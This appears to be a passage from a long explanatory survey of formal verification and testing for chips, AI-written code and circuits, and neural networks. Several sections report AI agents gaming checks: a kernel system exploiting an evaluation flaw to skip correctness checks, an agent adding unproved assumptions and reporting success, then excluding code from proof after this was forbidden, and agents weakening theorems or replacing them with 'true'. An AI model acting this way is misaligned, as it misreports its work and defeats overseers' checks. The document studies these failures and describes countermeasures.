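Manufacturers can rarely spend more than a few minutes testing each chip, so the companies that run data centres have to keep looking for faults. Mitra and colleagues report that, for one widely used type of machine, Google found only 12% of the defective ones by testing them before use. Later tests found 29%, investigations of crashes and other suspicious events found 49%, and checks built into important services found the remaining 10%.

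One of Google's tests is SiliFuzz, which Serebryany, Lifantsev and colleagues (2021) describe as a form of differential testing. Google doesn't have the RTL of the processors it buys, so it can't measure which parts of a chip a test exercises. SiliFuzz instead fuzzes two programs, one that decodes machine instructions and one that emulates a processor. It keeps the inputs that reach new code in either program, on the theory that these will also make a real chip do something unusual.

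SiliFuzz turns each input into a snapshot, which typically has under 100 bytes of code and runs in microseconds. The snapshot also records the starting contents of registers and memory, and the final contents that healthy processors produce. Google had about 500,000 snapshots in 2021 and ran them in the background on machines in normal use, taking four logical cores at a time for up to two minutes. If a core repeatedly ends with different contents over several days, Google treats the machine as defective. About 45% of the faults that SiliFuzz detected were ones no other tool had found. All but a few of the faults affected only one physical core.

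Comparing copies works well for finding manufacturing defects, because two processors with the same design are very unlikely to have the same defect, whereas Knight and Leveson's programmers often made the same mistakes. But the comparison can't find a design bug that every copy shares.

A newer tool compares a chip with itself, as Ormandy's fence test does. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Stanford and Google, describes a compiler extension that makes a program execute individual instructions twice with the same inputs and compare the results. The comparison can catch even permanent defects, because the ones that escape factory testing tend to depend on what else the chip is doing, such as which instructions it has just run, and this differs slightly between the two executions. On one server, integer addition failed at only 5 of the 1,202 places where the test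 programs used it. A defect that gave the same wrong answer both times would escape the comparison, but it would be relatively easy to catch at the factory.

The team ran these tests on more than 3,000 servers that Google knew or suspected to be defective and identified 100 faulty ones. The method found 69% more than SiliFuzz did. When the two results differed, both were wrong in 24% of cases. Since the method doesn't require knowing the right answer, engineers can turn almost any program into a test. Programs modelled on Google's ordinary workloads found 11 of the 100 faulty servers, all of which the specially written tests had missed. But checks of the final output caught six servers that the duplicated instructions did not, possibly because those chips made the same error both times. Checking every arithmetic instruction also makes a program take about 2.2 times as long.

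Meta combines three methods. Fleetscanner tests machines while they are out of service for maintenance, and covers them all every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work. Meta (2022) reports that tests of this kind find, within 15 days, 70% of the corruptions that maintenance testing finds in about six months, but only maintenance testing can find the other 30%. Hardware Sentinel looks for cores on which programs fail in unusual ways, and runs no tests itself. Meta says it outperforms the testing methods by 41%.

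### How often does the first version of a chip work?

Chip designers use most of the methods described so far before manufacture, but the first chips still usually have problems. When they do, the company corrects the design and has it manufactured again, which is called a respin. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens EDA, 2026), a survey by a company that sells chip design software, only 5% of respondents who worked on custom chips reported success with the first version, down from 14.4% in 2024.

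The survey had 604 participants, and Siemens EDA says 320 of them worked on custom chips. With 320 answers, chance would move a figure of 5% by only about 2.4 percentage points in either direction, so sampling error in the 2026 figure is too small to explain the drop. But the survey counted individuals' answers rather than projects, and a particularly large number of respondents worked on processors and AI chips, which are among the hardest to design.

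Comparisons with earlier years are weaker. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes Harry Foster, who leads the study, as saying that the success rate had historically been about 30% and was 24% in the survey before the 2024 one. But Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the 2024 survey recruited participants in a new way, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from 2007 to 2022. Many participants in 2024 also skipped some questions.

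Foster warns against attributing the decline to any single cause, such as larger designs or a shortage of engineers. Logic errors are still a major reason for respins, but participants also reported problems with firmware, security, power and timing. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* adds that a chip can fail even when each of its parts is correct and has passed its formal checks, because teams may have made unwritten assumptions about each other's parts.

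A respin before production also means engineers found the problem before customers did. The success rate therefore depends on both how many mistakes companies make and how thoroughly they test their first chips. It excludes bugs that customers find later, like the Pentium's.

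## Do these checks hold when an AI writes the code or the circuit?

Translation validation and equivalence checking compare only the old and new versions of the code or circuit. They don't depend on how the new version was produced, so they work equally well when a language model wrote it.

An AI author may adapt to the check, whereas a compiler gets no feedback from its validator. An AI system that optimises code usually runs the check itself many times and keeps the fastest version that passes. Suppose a test suite misses one wrong program in a thousand. If a compiler makes a single mistake, the tests have a 99.9% chance of catching it. A search that tries 10,000 wrong programs will find about ten that pass, and these may well be the fastest candidates, because skipping part of the work saves time. If developers then train a model on the results, it learns to write more programs like them.

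A sound proof of equivalence removes this problem. No wrong program can pass the proof check, so a longer search can only find additional correct ones. The remaining danger is that the agent proves something other than what its users wanted.

### GPU kernels that only had to pass a test

Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most AI models, execute small programs called kernels. Each kernel does one job, such as multiplying two matrices. Fast kernels are hard to write, so many researchers have tried to get AI to write them. In KernelBench, the usual benchmark, a model is given an operation written in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, and has to write a faster kernel for it. A kernel passes the standard test if its results are close to PyTorch's on five random inputs, all of the same size.

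In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, but outsiders could not confirm them. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels noticed that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code. Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that, in a number of cases, the exploit "allowed it to avoid checking for correctness".

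Sakana's researchers described a more careful system later that year. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, give these steps:

1. A language model translates the PyTorch operation into a CUDA kernel, and tries again with a summary of the errors if the kernel fails.
2. Several models propose eight new versions. Their instructions include up to five earlier kernels that passed, in order from slowest to fastest.
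3. Language models judge whether each proposal will compile, use memory correctly and calculate the right numbers. The four best proposals run on a real GPU.
4. The results go into an archive, and the process repeats from step 2.

In a design like this, any loophole spreads, because a kernel that passes by cheating and runs fast becomes an example for the next round. The system's average speedup on 200 KernelBench tasks was 3.13 times. After the researchers removed the tasks with known flaws, it was 1.49 times.

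In some of the flawed tasks, every correct output lies between −0.01 and 0.01. KernelBench's standard test tolerates errors of about 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass. Another task averages a set of numbers and then applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The average is a single number, so its share is always 1, whatever the input. The system's kernel used the constant 1 and ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. This kernel is correct for ordinary numbers, and an equivalence proof restricted to them would succeed. The mistake is in the task, which presumably was never meant to have a constant answer.

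Models can also pass without writing a kernel. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six models on writing kernels in a particular GPU language and measured which code the programs spent their time running. One model, Kimi-K2.6, got 23 operations right, but only 10 of its programs spent most of their time in the requested language. The others mostly called existing library routines. An equivalence proof would accept those programs too, because their answers are right.

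### How many accepted kernels are wrong?

In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) tested kernels that another project had already accepted. The kernels came from a public collection of 8,920 examples for training models to write kernels. Shah and Shrestha selected the common types of operation, kept only kernels with a recorded speedup, and dropped those that their tools could not compile or test, which left 2,638.

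They then ran up to ten checks on each kernel, using the original PyTorch code as the reference. These checks failed most often, or are the easiest to interpret:

| What the kernel should do | Kernels that failed | Share of kernels the check applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Return NaN or infinity wherever the original does | 868 | 34.2% |
| Give close results on varied inputs, including very large and very small numbers | 608 | 23.6% |
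| Work on inputs of other sizes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keep running totals in full precision | 352 | 13.8% |
| Give identical results on five runs | 126 | 4.9% |

62.1% of the kernels failed at least one check. Some failures depend on how much rounding error a user will accept, so Shah and Shrestha also counted only those that would be failures at any tolerance, such as a crash or a result that changes from run to run. They found such failures in 39.5% of the kernels.

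Most of the 39.5% comes from the first row, which counts kernels that replaced a NaN or an infinity with an ordinary number. NaN, "not a number", is what a processor returns for calculations like 0/0. Without this check, the figure falls to 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha still have a case for including it. PyTorch's NaN is a definite result, unlike poison in LLVM, so a kernel that returns something else is not a refinement. Such a kernel also hides errors that engineers would otherwise notice when a NaN spreads through a training run. But a user whose data never contains a NaN or an infinity would not notice the difference, so 39.5% is not the share of kernels that give wrong answers in everyday use.

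One of the clearer failures was a matrix multiplication that returned the same block of memory on every call, so each new result overwrote the previous one. Reusing the memory also caused its recorded speedup of about four times.

KernelBench's standard test accepted 1,487 kernels that failed Shah and Shrestha's checks and rejected only 14 that passed them. The researchers examined 31 of the disputed kernels by hand. They judged 16 plainly broken and 8 wrong only under a strict tolerance, and discarded 7 as outside the scope of the checks. They also tested 213 kernels marked as correct in Sakana's archive. Excluding checks of numerical precision, which these kernels were not designed to pass, 20.2% failed, mostly on inputs of a different size. Only one gave wrong values on varied inputs of the original size.

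Better tests would catch many of these faults. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted typical language-model mistakes in nine kernels and mixed them with 15 correct ones. Running the kernels on random inputs of varying sizes and comparing their outputs with a high-precision reference exposed all nine faulty kernels and raised no false alarms. Because the experiment used only nine faults, all chosen by the researcher, it shows that the method can work but not how many faults it would miss.

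### Letting the old program be the specification

Ye and colleagues cite the kernel audit as a reason to require proofs instead. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 189 short functions written in Lean and asked for faster versions, each with a proof that it returns the same result as the original on every valid input. The agent succeeded on 156. The median speedup over all 189 was only about 12%, but a few functions became thousands of times faster.

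One of these finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence, the longest series of rising numbers left after deleting some items from a list. For 3, 1, 2, 5 the answer is 3, from 1, 2, 5. The original considers both keeping and skipping each number, which can take 2^n steps for a list of n numbers. The new version works backwards and records the longest series that starts at each number:

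| Number | Longest series starting there | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3, 5 | 2 |

This version takes about n² steps and ran more than 4,000 times as fast on the benchmark's inputs. The proof uses induction on the list to show that, for every tail of the list and every number that could precede it, the table lookup gives the same result as the original search. It covers lists of any length. Tests could not compare the two versions on long lists because the original could need about 10^18 steps for 60 numbers.

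The theorem is only that the two functions are equal, so nobody has to write a specification, which is a common source of errors. If a sorting function's specification required only that the output be in order, an agent could satisfy it with a function that always returns an empty list. Requiring equality with an existing sorting function rules this out.

Requiring exact equality can also be too strict. Adding floating-point numbers in a different order usually changes the rounding, so the requirement would rule out many of the changes that make GPU kernels fast. Ye and colleagues suggest proving that the results stay within an error limit instead, but someone then has to choose a limit tight enough to stop the agent from dropping behaviour users rely on.

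### What the equivalence proof leaves out

Few everyday programs are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues also built a system of agents that translates programs from C, C++, Go and Rust. In 17 of the translated programs, an agent chose functions to speed up and produced 92 proved rewrites. The team timed each program on three typical tasks. Of the 51 tasks, 47 ran faster, and the average speedup across all 51 was 12%.

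The proofs compare the faster Lean program with the slower one. They don't establish that the Lean translation matches the original, which the team could only test. Across all 40 translated programs, the Lean versions passed 87.7% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. For the file archiver 7-Zip, the figure was 62.7%. The agents had also written their own tests during translation. To measure how thorough these were, the team planted 190 small faults in the original programs, and the tests caught 101 of them.

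The proofs also don't cover functions that read files, use the network or call code outside Lean, because Lean doesn't define what those operations do. Users have to trust Lean's compiler to translate the proved program correctly. If the original function has a bug, the new one must have the same bug to satisfy the theorem.

Translating the programs into Lean also slowed them down far more than the optimisation sped them up. On average, the optimised Lean programs ran at about a seventh of the speed of the originals and were faster on only 3 of the 51 tasks. The results show that agents can optimise code and prove the changes correct, but not yet that this is a practical way to speed up existing C or Rust programs.

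Checking the AI's rewrite in the language it is written in avoids the translation, but the limits of automatic tools then apply again. Ye and colleagues point out that the automatic checker Alive2 accepted only 38.2% of the test programs for LLM-Vectorizer, a tool that uses a language model to rewrite loops so they process several elements at once.

### Circuits that agents rewrite

Chip designers already have equivalence checkers that work on ordinary RTL, so they can apply the same idea without translating anything. *ARES*, a January 2027 conference paper by Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues, describes an agent that repeatedly edits a circuit to make it smaller, faster and more power-efficient. Each new version has to pass 10,000 random tests, and a sequential equivalence checker has to prove that it behaves like the original design. Synthesis software then produces a netlist, and the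 agent keeps the version if the product of area, power and delay has fallen.

On three designs that the researchers had not used to tune the system, this product fell by 22–28% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and by 18–34% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Because the checker compares every version with the original design, small errors can't build up over dozens of edits. The proof covers only the RTL, though. The team used only the random tests to check the netlist, which a manufacturer would use to make the chip.

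The largest improvement came on a circuit that was checked less strictly. A language model drafted the circuit, which multiplies and adds numbers in several compact formats, and the agent then optimised it. The product of area, power and delay fell from 174.8 to 49.3 on average, closing 91% of the gap to a version that experts had optimised by hand. Instead of proving equivalence, the researchers tested the circuit's accuracy on 100,000 random blocks of numbers per format, allowing errors of up to 0.1%. Ordinary equivalence checkers also struggle most with arithmetic circuits, so the designs that AI optimisation could improve most may be among the hardest to prove equivalent.

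### When there is no old design to compare with

If an engineer asks a model for a new circuit in plain English, there is no earlier version to serve as the specification. The engineer can instead ask several models for the same circuit and trust a design if the models' designs agree. *NoTB* (Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 70 design tasks, with up to five designs per task from each of four models released in 2025.

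The researchers first judged agreement by simulation. A language model wrote a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a circuit and records the outputs, and the researchers grouped designs whose outputs matched. They accepted a task if its largest group included designs from all four models, then used the benchmark's official tests to check whether those designs were correct. Every testbench was run on the same designs, but 43% of the accepted designs were correct when Claude had written the testbench, compared with 84% when Gemini or GPT had. On one task, Claude's testbench put four faulty designs in the same group as sixteen correct ones because its inputs never made their outputs differ.

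Asking a model to judge the designs directly was also unreliable. Gemini accepted 48% of the faulty designs written by GPT, but only 11% of those written by Qwen.

The researchers' remedy was to group designs only if a sequential equivalence checker proved that they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. This removed the testbench from the decision:

| Models represented in the largest group | Tasks accepted | Correct |
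|---|---|---|
| All four | 19 | 18 (95%) |
| At least three | 23 | 20 (87%) |
| At least two | 34 | 29 (85%) |
| Any number | 70 | 44 (63%) |

The top row has only 19 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 99%. The method also leaves most tasks undecided. Alvanaki and colleagues present it as a way to choose which designs to trust early in a project, before a proper testbench exists.

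The equivalence proofs show only that the designs agree with each other. Several models can make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's student programmers did, and in one of the 19 cases all four models did.

### One person, from application to chip

Agents can also write a new specification along with the design. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), Hickey, a formal methods specialist, describes how he directed five AI agents, all Claude models, for five weeks. They produced application code, a compiler, a small operating system and a RISC-V processor, which he submitted to Tiny Tapeout, a service that manufactures small community designs. No human wrote any of the RTL or reviewed any of the proofs.

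Different tools check different links in this chain:

| Link | How it is checked |
|---|---|
| From the specification to the generated parts of the circuit | Proofs that Lean's kernel checks |
| From the generated parts to the Verilog that the design tools read | Equivalence checking with a SAT solver |
| From the Verilog to the netlist | Equivalence checking with a SAT solver |
| From the netlist to the physical chip | Nothing yet, since delivery is expected in May 2027 |

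The Lean proofs cover only part of the processor. The first design Hickey submitted had 902 flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit. Of these, 288 came from parts that a program had generated from the Lean development. The other 614 came from Verilog that the agents wrote directly. An equivalence check can show that synthesis preserved the behavior of this Verilog, but not that the Verilog was correct. Hickey later revised the design and gives no equivalent figure for the final version.

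The project took a lot of Hickey's attention even though he read no proofs. In a window of almost five days near the end, he spent about 37 hours on what the theorems should say and on major design decisions. Over two weeks of related work on mathematics, the agents logged the errors they caught, in entries numbered up to 256. These include overly broad claims and mistakes in theorem statements. Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record, but this follows from using Lean's kernel and does not show that every theorem was the right one.

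### Proofs that missed the bug

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives examples of correct proofs that missed real faults. Philipp, who works for a German security company, had AI agents write cryptography and network software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada made for verification. SPARK's prover turns the code and its specification into small logical claims, called proof obligations, and passes them to SMT solvers. The prover proved all 49,280 obligations for this software.

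For most of the software, these obligations only ruled out errors such as overflow or reading outside an array. One program implemented SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers. Both sides compute an encryption key by hashing several values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them:

```
required:  hash(K, H, X, session)
written:   hash(K, X, H, session)
```

Every obligation passed because none specified the order. The initial exchange between the two computers also worked, since it doesn't use this key. The fault appeared only when the program received its first encrypted message from OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, and could not decrypt it. Two copies of the agent's program would have made the same swap and decrypted each other's messages, so the test needed an independent implementation.

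In another case, an encryption routine packed two bits into each number, which was right for the smallest version of the standard but wrong for the larger ones. The proofs passed, and the routine matched the official test values for the smallest version. The test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

The agents still saved a lot of work. Philipp estimates that one encryption module took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for something comparable. That is a single comparison, and other tests are still needed.

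### How agents get round a proof

The faults in Philipp's software were honest mistakes in what the agent proved, but he also found the agent evading the prover. When it couldn't prove some obligations for an encryption module, it added `pragma Assume` statements, which tell the prover to accept a claim without proof, and reported success. Philipp forbade this in the agent's instructions. The agent later achieved much the same effect by marking sections of code as excluded from proof. Some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded, so an automatic ban would not work and people have to review each exclusion.

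In the compiler projects, too, Paraskevopoulou caught her agent weakening a theorem without reporting it, and the agents that translated CompCert to Lean replaced 1,091 theorems with "true". A theorem can also be too weak from the start, like a compiler correctness theorem that holds even if the compiler rejects every program. Rinard's agent ruled this out for Axon with a second proof.

Ye and colleagues use an acceptance program that blocks the main evasions automatically. It copies the agent's new function and proof into a fresh version of the project before checking them:

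| Evasion | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Prove a weaker theorem | The theorem has to state that the new function equals the original |
| Change the original function to make the proof easier | Every existing definition stays identical, byte for byte |
| Add a convenient assumption | The proof may depend only on Lean's three standard axioms |
| Leave a gap in the proof | Lean records a gap as an extra axiom, so the same audit finds it |
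| Prove one function and run another | The agent may not use the Lean features that substitute different code when the program is compiled |

The program also rejects proofs that rely on running compiled code, because a compiler bug could make a false claim look proved. The results still depend on the kernel being correct. A kernel bug is more worrying here than with proofs that people write in good faith, because the search keeps any proof the kernel accepts.

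These countermeasures work well for optimisation because the original function determines the theorem in advance. For new software, someone has to choose the theorem. Hickey forbids an agent to weaken the theorem it is trying to prove. Any change to the theorem counts as a design decision and goes into a permanent record. His agents also write a simpler version of each specification for him to read, along with a proof that the full specification implies it. If the simple version describes what he wants, the system has at least that property, even if he never reads the full specification. He still has to notice if the simple version leaves something out, such as the order of the values in an SSH key.

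## Can a trained neural network be proved to meet a specification?

A checker can read the source code of an AI-written program, as it can for any other program. The AI model that wrote the program is a neural network whose weights stay fixed once training ends, so a solver can search for an input that makes the network break a rule, just as it searches for an input on which two circuits give different outputs.

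### Bounding a network with two inputs

Many networks consist of weighted sums and a simple function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a tiny example with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)

Suppose the specification is that y is never negative. The quickest check tracks the range of each value. The sum a + b lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. This shows only that y is at least 0 − 1 = −1. The bound is loose because the first ReLU is 0 only when a is 0 and the second is 1 only when a is 1, so the two can't happen together.

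A better check keeps formulas instead of ranges. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. With a − b in place of z, this gives

y ≥ (a + b) − (a − b + 1)/2 = a/2 + 3b/2 − 1/2,

which is at least −1/2. To remove the remaining error, the verifier considers two cases:

- If a ≥ b, then ReLU(a − b) is a − b, so y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which is at least 0.
- If a < b, then ReLU(a − b) is 0, so y = a + b, which is also at least 0.

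The specification therefore holds for every input. The other ReLU needs no split, because a + b is never negative. If the specification had instead required y to be at most 1.5, the verifier could have returned the counterexample a = b = 1, where y is 2.

The best current verifiers do the same on a larger scale. They use bound propagation, which carries linear bounds like the one above from layer to layer. If the final bound is too loose, they use branch and bound, which picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign, splits the problem in two, and computes new bounds for each half.

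### Networks that keep aircraft apart

If n ReLUs could each be on or off, there can be 2^n cases to check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. Specialised tools of the time could handle only very small networks, such as a single layer of 10 to 20 ReLUs.

Reluplex is an SMT solver that avoids most of the splitting. It represents each ReLU with two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows them to take values that violate the ReLU function. It then corrects those values with an extension of the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, and splits only on the ReLUs it can't resolve this way.

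Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing two aircraft's positions and motion, and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which can each be active or inactive, so checking every combination separately would mean about 2 × 10^90 cases. The team proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the two aircraft are far enough apart, and never when they are close and on a collision course.

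Some of these early checks took days, and others never finished. The ACAS Xu networks are now a routine test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. A deliberately simple entry, which computes linear bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139.

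### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, does bound propagation on a graphics processor and adjusts its bounding lines to make the final bound as tight as possible. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
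|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Filters for sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16, which classifies photos | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Networks that sort small photos into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign networks with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

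The number of parameters, which are mostly weights, matters less than how much of the network is uncertain for the inputs in question. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG16, the largest network in the competition, but failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG16 problems let only a single pixel change, so most ReLUs have inputs of a known sign. Transformers, the design behind language models, also multiply changing values by each other, and straight lines approximate these products badly.

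Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the problems' designers had removed most of the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that answered "proved" every time could have got the same score. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other problems.

The designers made the transformers easier to verify by limiting them to two or three layers and replacing one standard component. The transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test photos correctly. The property to be proved is also modest, requiring only that the label stay the same when no colour value in a photo changes by more than 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

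Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly label well over 90% of the test photos in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. Ladner and colleagues report that a network trained to withstand changes of up to 2 in each colour value labelled 83.5% correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that, for 66.0% of the photos, the label was correct and no such change would alter it. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

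### Can users trust the verifiers?

Verifiers have bugs too. NeuralSAT, a well-established tool, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, 86 of them on the sentence filters. The winner had one such result, and Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write it in about two months.

The competition can't catch every false proof. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers learn that a "proved" result is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample and running the network confirms it. Some problems now contain hard-to-find counterexamples that the designers planted. In the long term, the organisers want each tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check, as Pnueli and his co-authors proposed for compilers.

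Another gap is that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds after each operation. If the network only narrowly meets its specification, a property can hold in exact arithmetic but fail on the machine. Axon's proofs similarly missed the effect of the fused multiply-add instruction.

### From small networks to language models

The largest language models are far beyond this scale. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG16.

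The number of possible inputs is also a problem. A language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible inputs of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to run it on all of them. To avoid this, a verifier needs a compact description of the inputs, such as "a and b lie between 0 and 1".

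Researchers have built such descriptions for small variations of a single sentence. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, which can be seen as a point in space. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) find the smallest convex shape that contains the points for a word and all its synonyms. Together, the shapes for all the words cover every combination of synonyms, so the verifier doesn't have to list them.

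The verifier would then have to carry this set through the whole model. Each layer adds some slack to the bounds, which often become too loose to be useful. Ladner and Althoff therefore analysed one layer at a time, in models of up to about two billion parameters, and estimated the set of inputs to each layer from samples. Their proofs cover single layers and don't yet combine into a proof about the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives bounds on the attention step, which selects the tokens a transformer draws information from, but only for the first two layers of GPT-2.

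Faster verifiers would often find that the property is false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed in 21% of cases. A changed prediction isn't always a fault, because a synonym can make a different continuation more natural.

### Nobody has a formula for "harmless"

Even a verifier that could handle any model would need a property to check. For ACAS Xu, the inputs are physical quantities, so engineers could define "close" and "on a collision course" in numbers. Chatbot developers want their models to be harmless and honest, but nobody has managed to write either property as a condition on inputs and outputs. The same paragraph about growing bacteria can help a student or a poisoner. Whether a statement is honest depends on what the speaker believes, and what a language model believes is an open research question.

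Researchers therefore verify properties they can write down. The most common is local robustness, which requires that small changes to a particular input don't change the answer. It needs no general definition of a right answer, but it is a weak requirement, because a network that gives every photo the same label meets it.

Other specifications in the competition require more. A network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last must give an answer within a set range for certain sensor readings. One that predicts the best settings for a power grid must not give settings that overload the lines by more than a given amount. These properties are useful, but they apply to narrow tasks whose inputs and outputs have known units.

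The sentence filters come closest to a specification for a chatbot. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. To build the specification, researchers took one such question, generated variations with the same meaning, and converted each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates. They then drew the smallest box containing these points and required the filter to recognise every point in the box.

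The winner proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes, which belong to this filter and a similar one for medical questions. Each proof covers infinitely many points, but a user can still phrase the question in a way that falls outside every box. A counterexample may also be a point that no real sentence produces. The proofs don't cover the much larger network that first converts the sentence into numbers, or what the chatbot says next.

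Developers could instead train a second network to recognise harmful text, and use it as the specification for the first. But any harmful text that the second network misses would count as correct. If developers also trained the first network to satisfy this specification, it could learn to produce the harmful text that the second network misses, as the search for fast GPU kernels found programs that exploited flaws in their tests.

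### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

For tasks with an exact specification, understanding how a network works can make a proof shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this on single-layer transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. The goal was to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible lists.

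Suppose each list has four numbers from 0 to 63. The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64^4, or 16,777,216, lists and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the work grows by a factor of 64 with every number added to the list.

A shorter proof uses the structure of the model. The model produces its answer at the last position, where the attention step takes a weighted average of information from the whole list. If the order of the numbers before the last one doesn't matter, each number in the list pushes the model towards the right answer or a particular wrong one, with a strength that depends only on that number and the last number in the list. The model gives the right answer if the pushes towards it add up to more than those against it.

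Once the largest and last numbers are fixed, the worst possible list fills every other place with whichever number does the most harm. If the model gets that list right, it gets every list with the same largest and last numbers right. The proof therefore has to cover only the combinations of largest, last and most harmful number, and there are at most 64^3, or 262,144, of these, however long the list is. Any answer that the proof can't show to be right counts as wrong, so the result is a lower bound on accuracy.

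To shorten the proof further, researchers have to know what the model has learned. They might find that it attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. The proof can then replace a large table of attention scores with a simple rule, plus a limit on how far the real scores differ from it.

That leftover error is the main difficulty. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which moves the result up or down by 0.01. If the directions are random, the total is typically about 0.1. But a proof has to cover the worst case, in which all the effects point the same way and the total is 1. Examining each effect could rule this out, but the proof would no longer be short. The errors also build up from one part of the model to the next. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle.

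They compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models and found preliminary evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs. They also found that a more accurate explanation gives a better bound. Two later groups of researchers have also used the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats it as a way to grade explanations of how a model works, because a vague or mistaken explanation leads to a weak guarantee or a long proof.

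But the models in the 2024 experiment lacked components that every modern language model has, and the researchers learned nothing fundamentally new about the models from the proofs. Gross and colleagues suggest that larger models may need estimates based on typical errors instead of proofs that allow for the worst case. Those estimates would probably be more useful, but they would lack the certainty of a proof.

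Another approach is to replace the network with a program that has been proved correct. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool worked out the network's algorithm and wrote it as a Python program. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the algorithm is correct for all numbers. Using the proved program instead of the network avoids the leftover error. But addition has a simple specification, and the speaker calls this a toy example.

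### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee about their effects on the world, and they divide the task into three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's surroundings respond to what it does.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
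- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The ACAS Xu proofs cover only the advice that the networks give. To prove that an aircraft won't collide with another, engineers would also need to model how both fly, how accurate their sensors are and what the other aircraft might do. The specification could then constrain the distance between the two aircraft, which is what people care about, instead of the networks' outputs.

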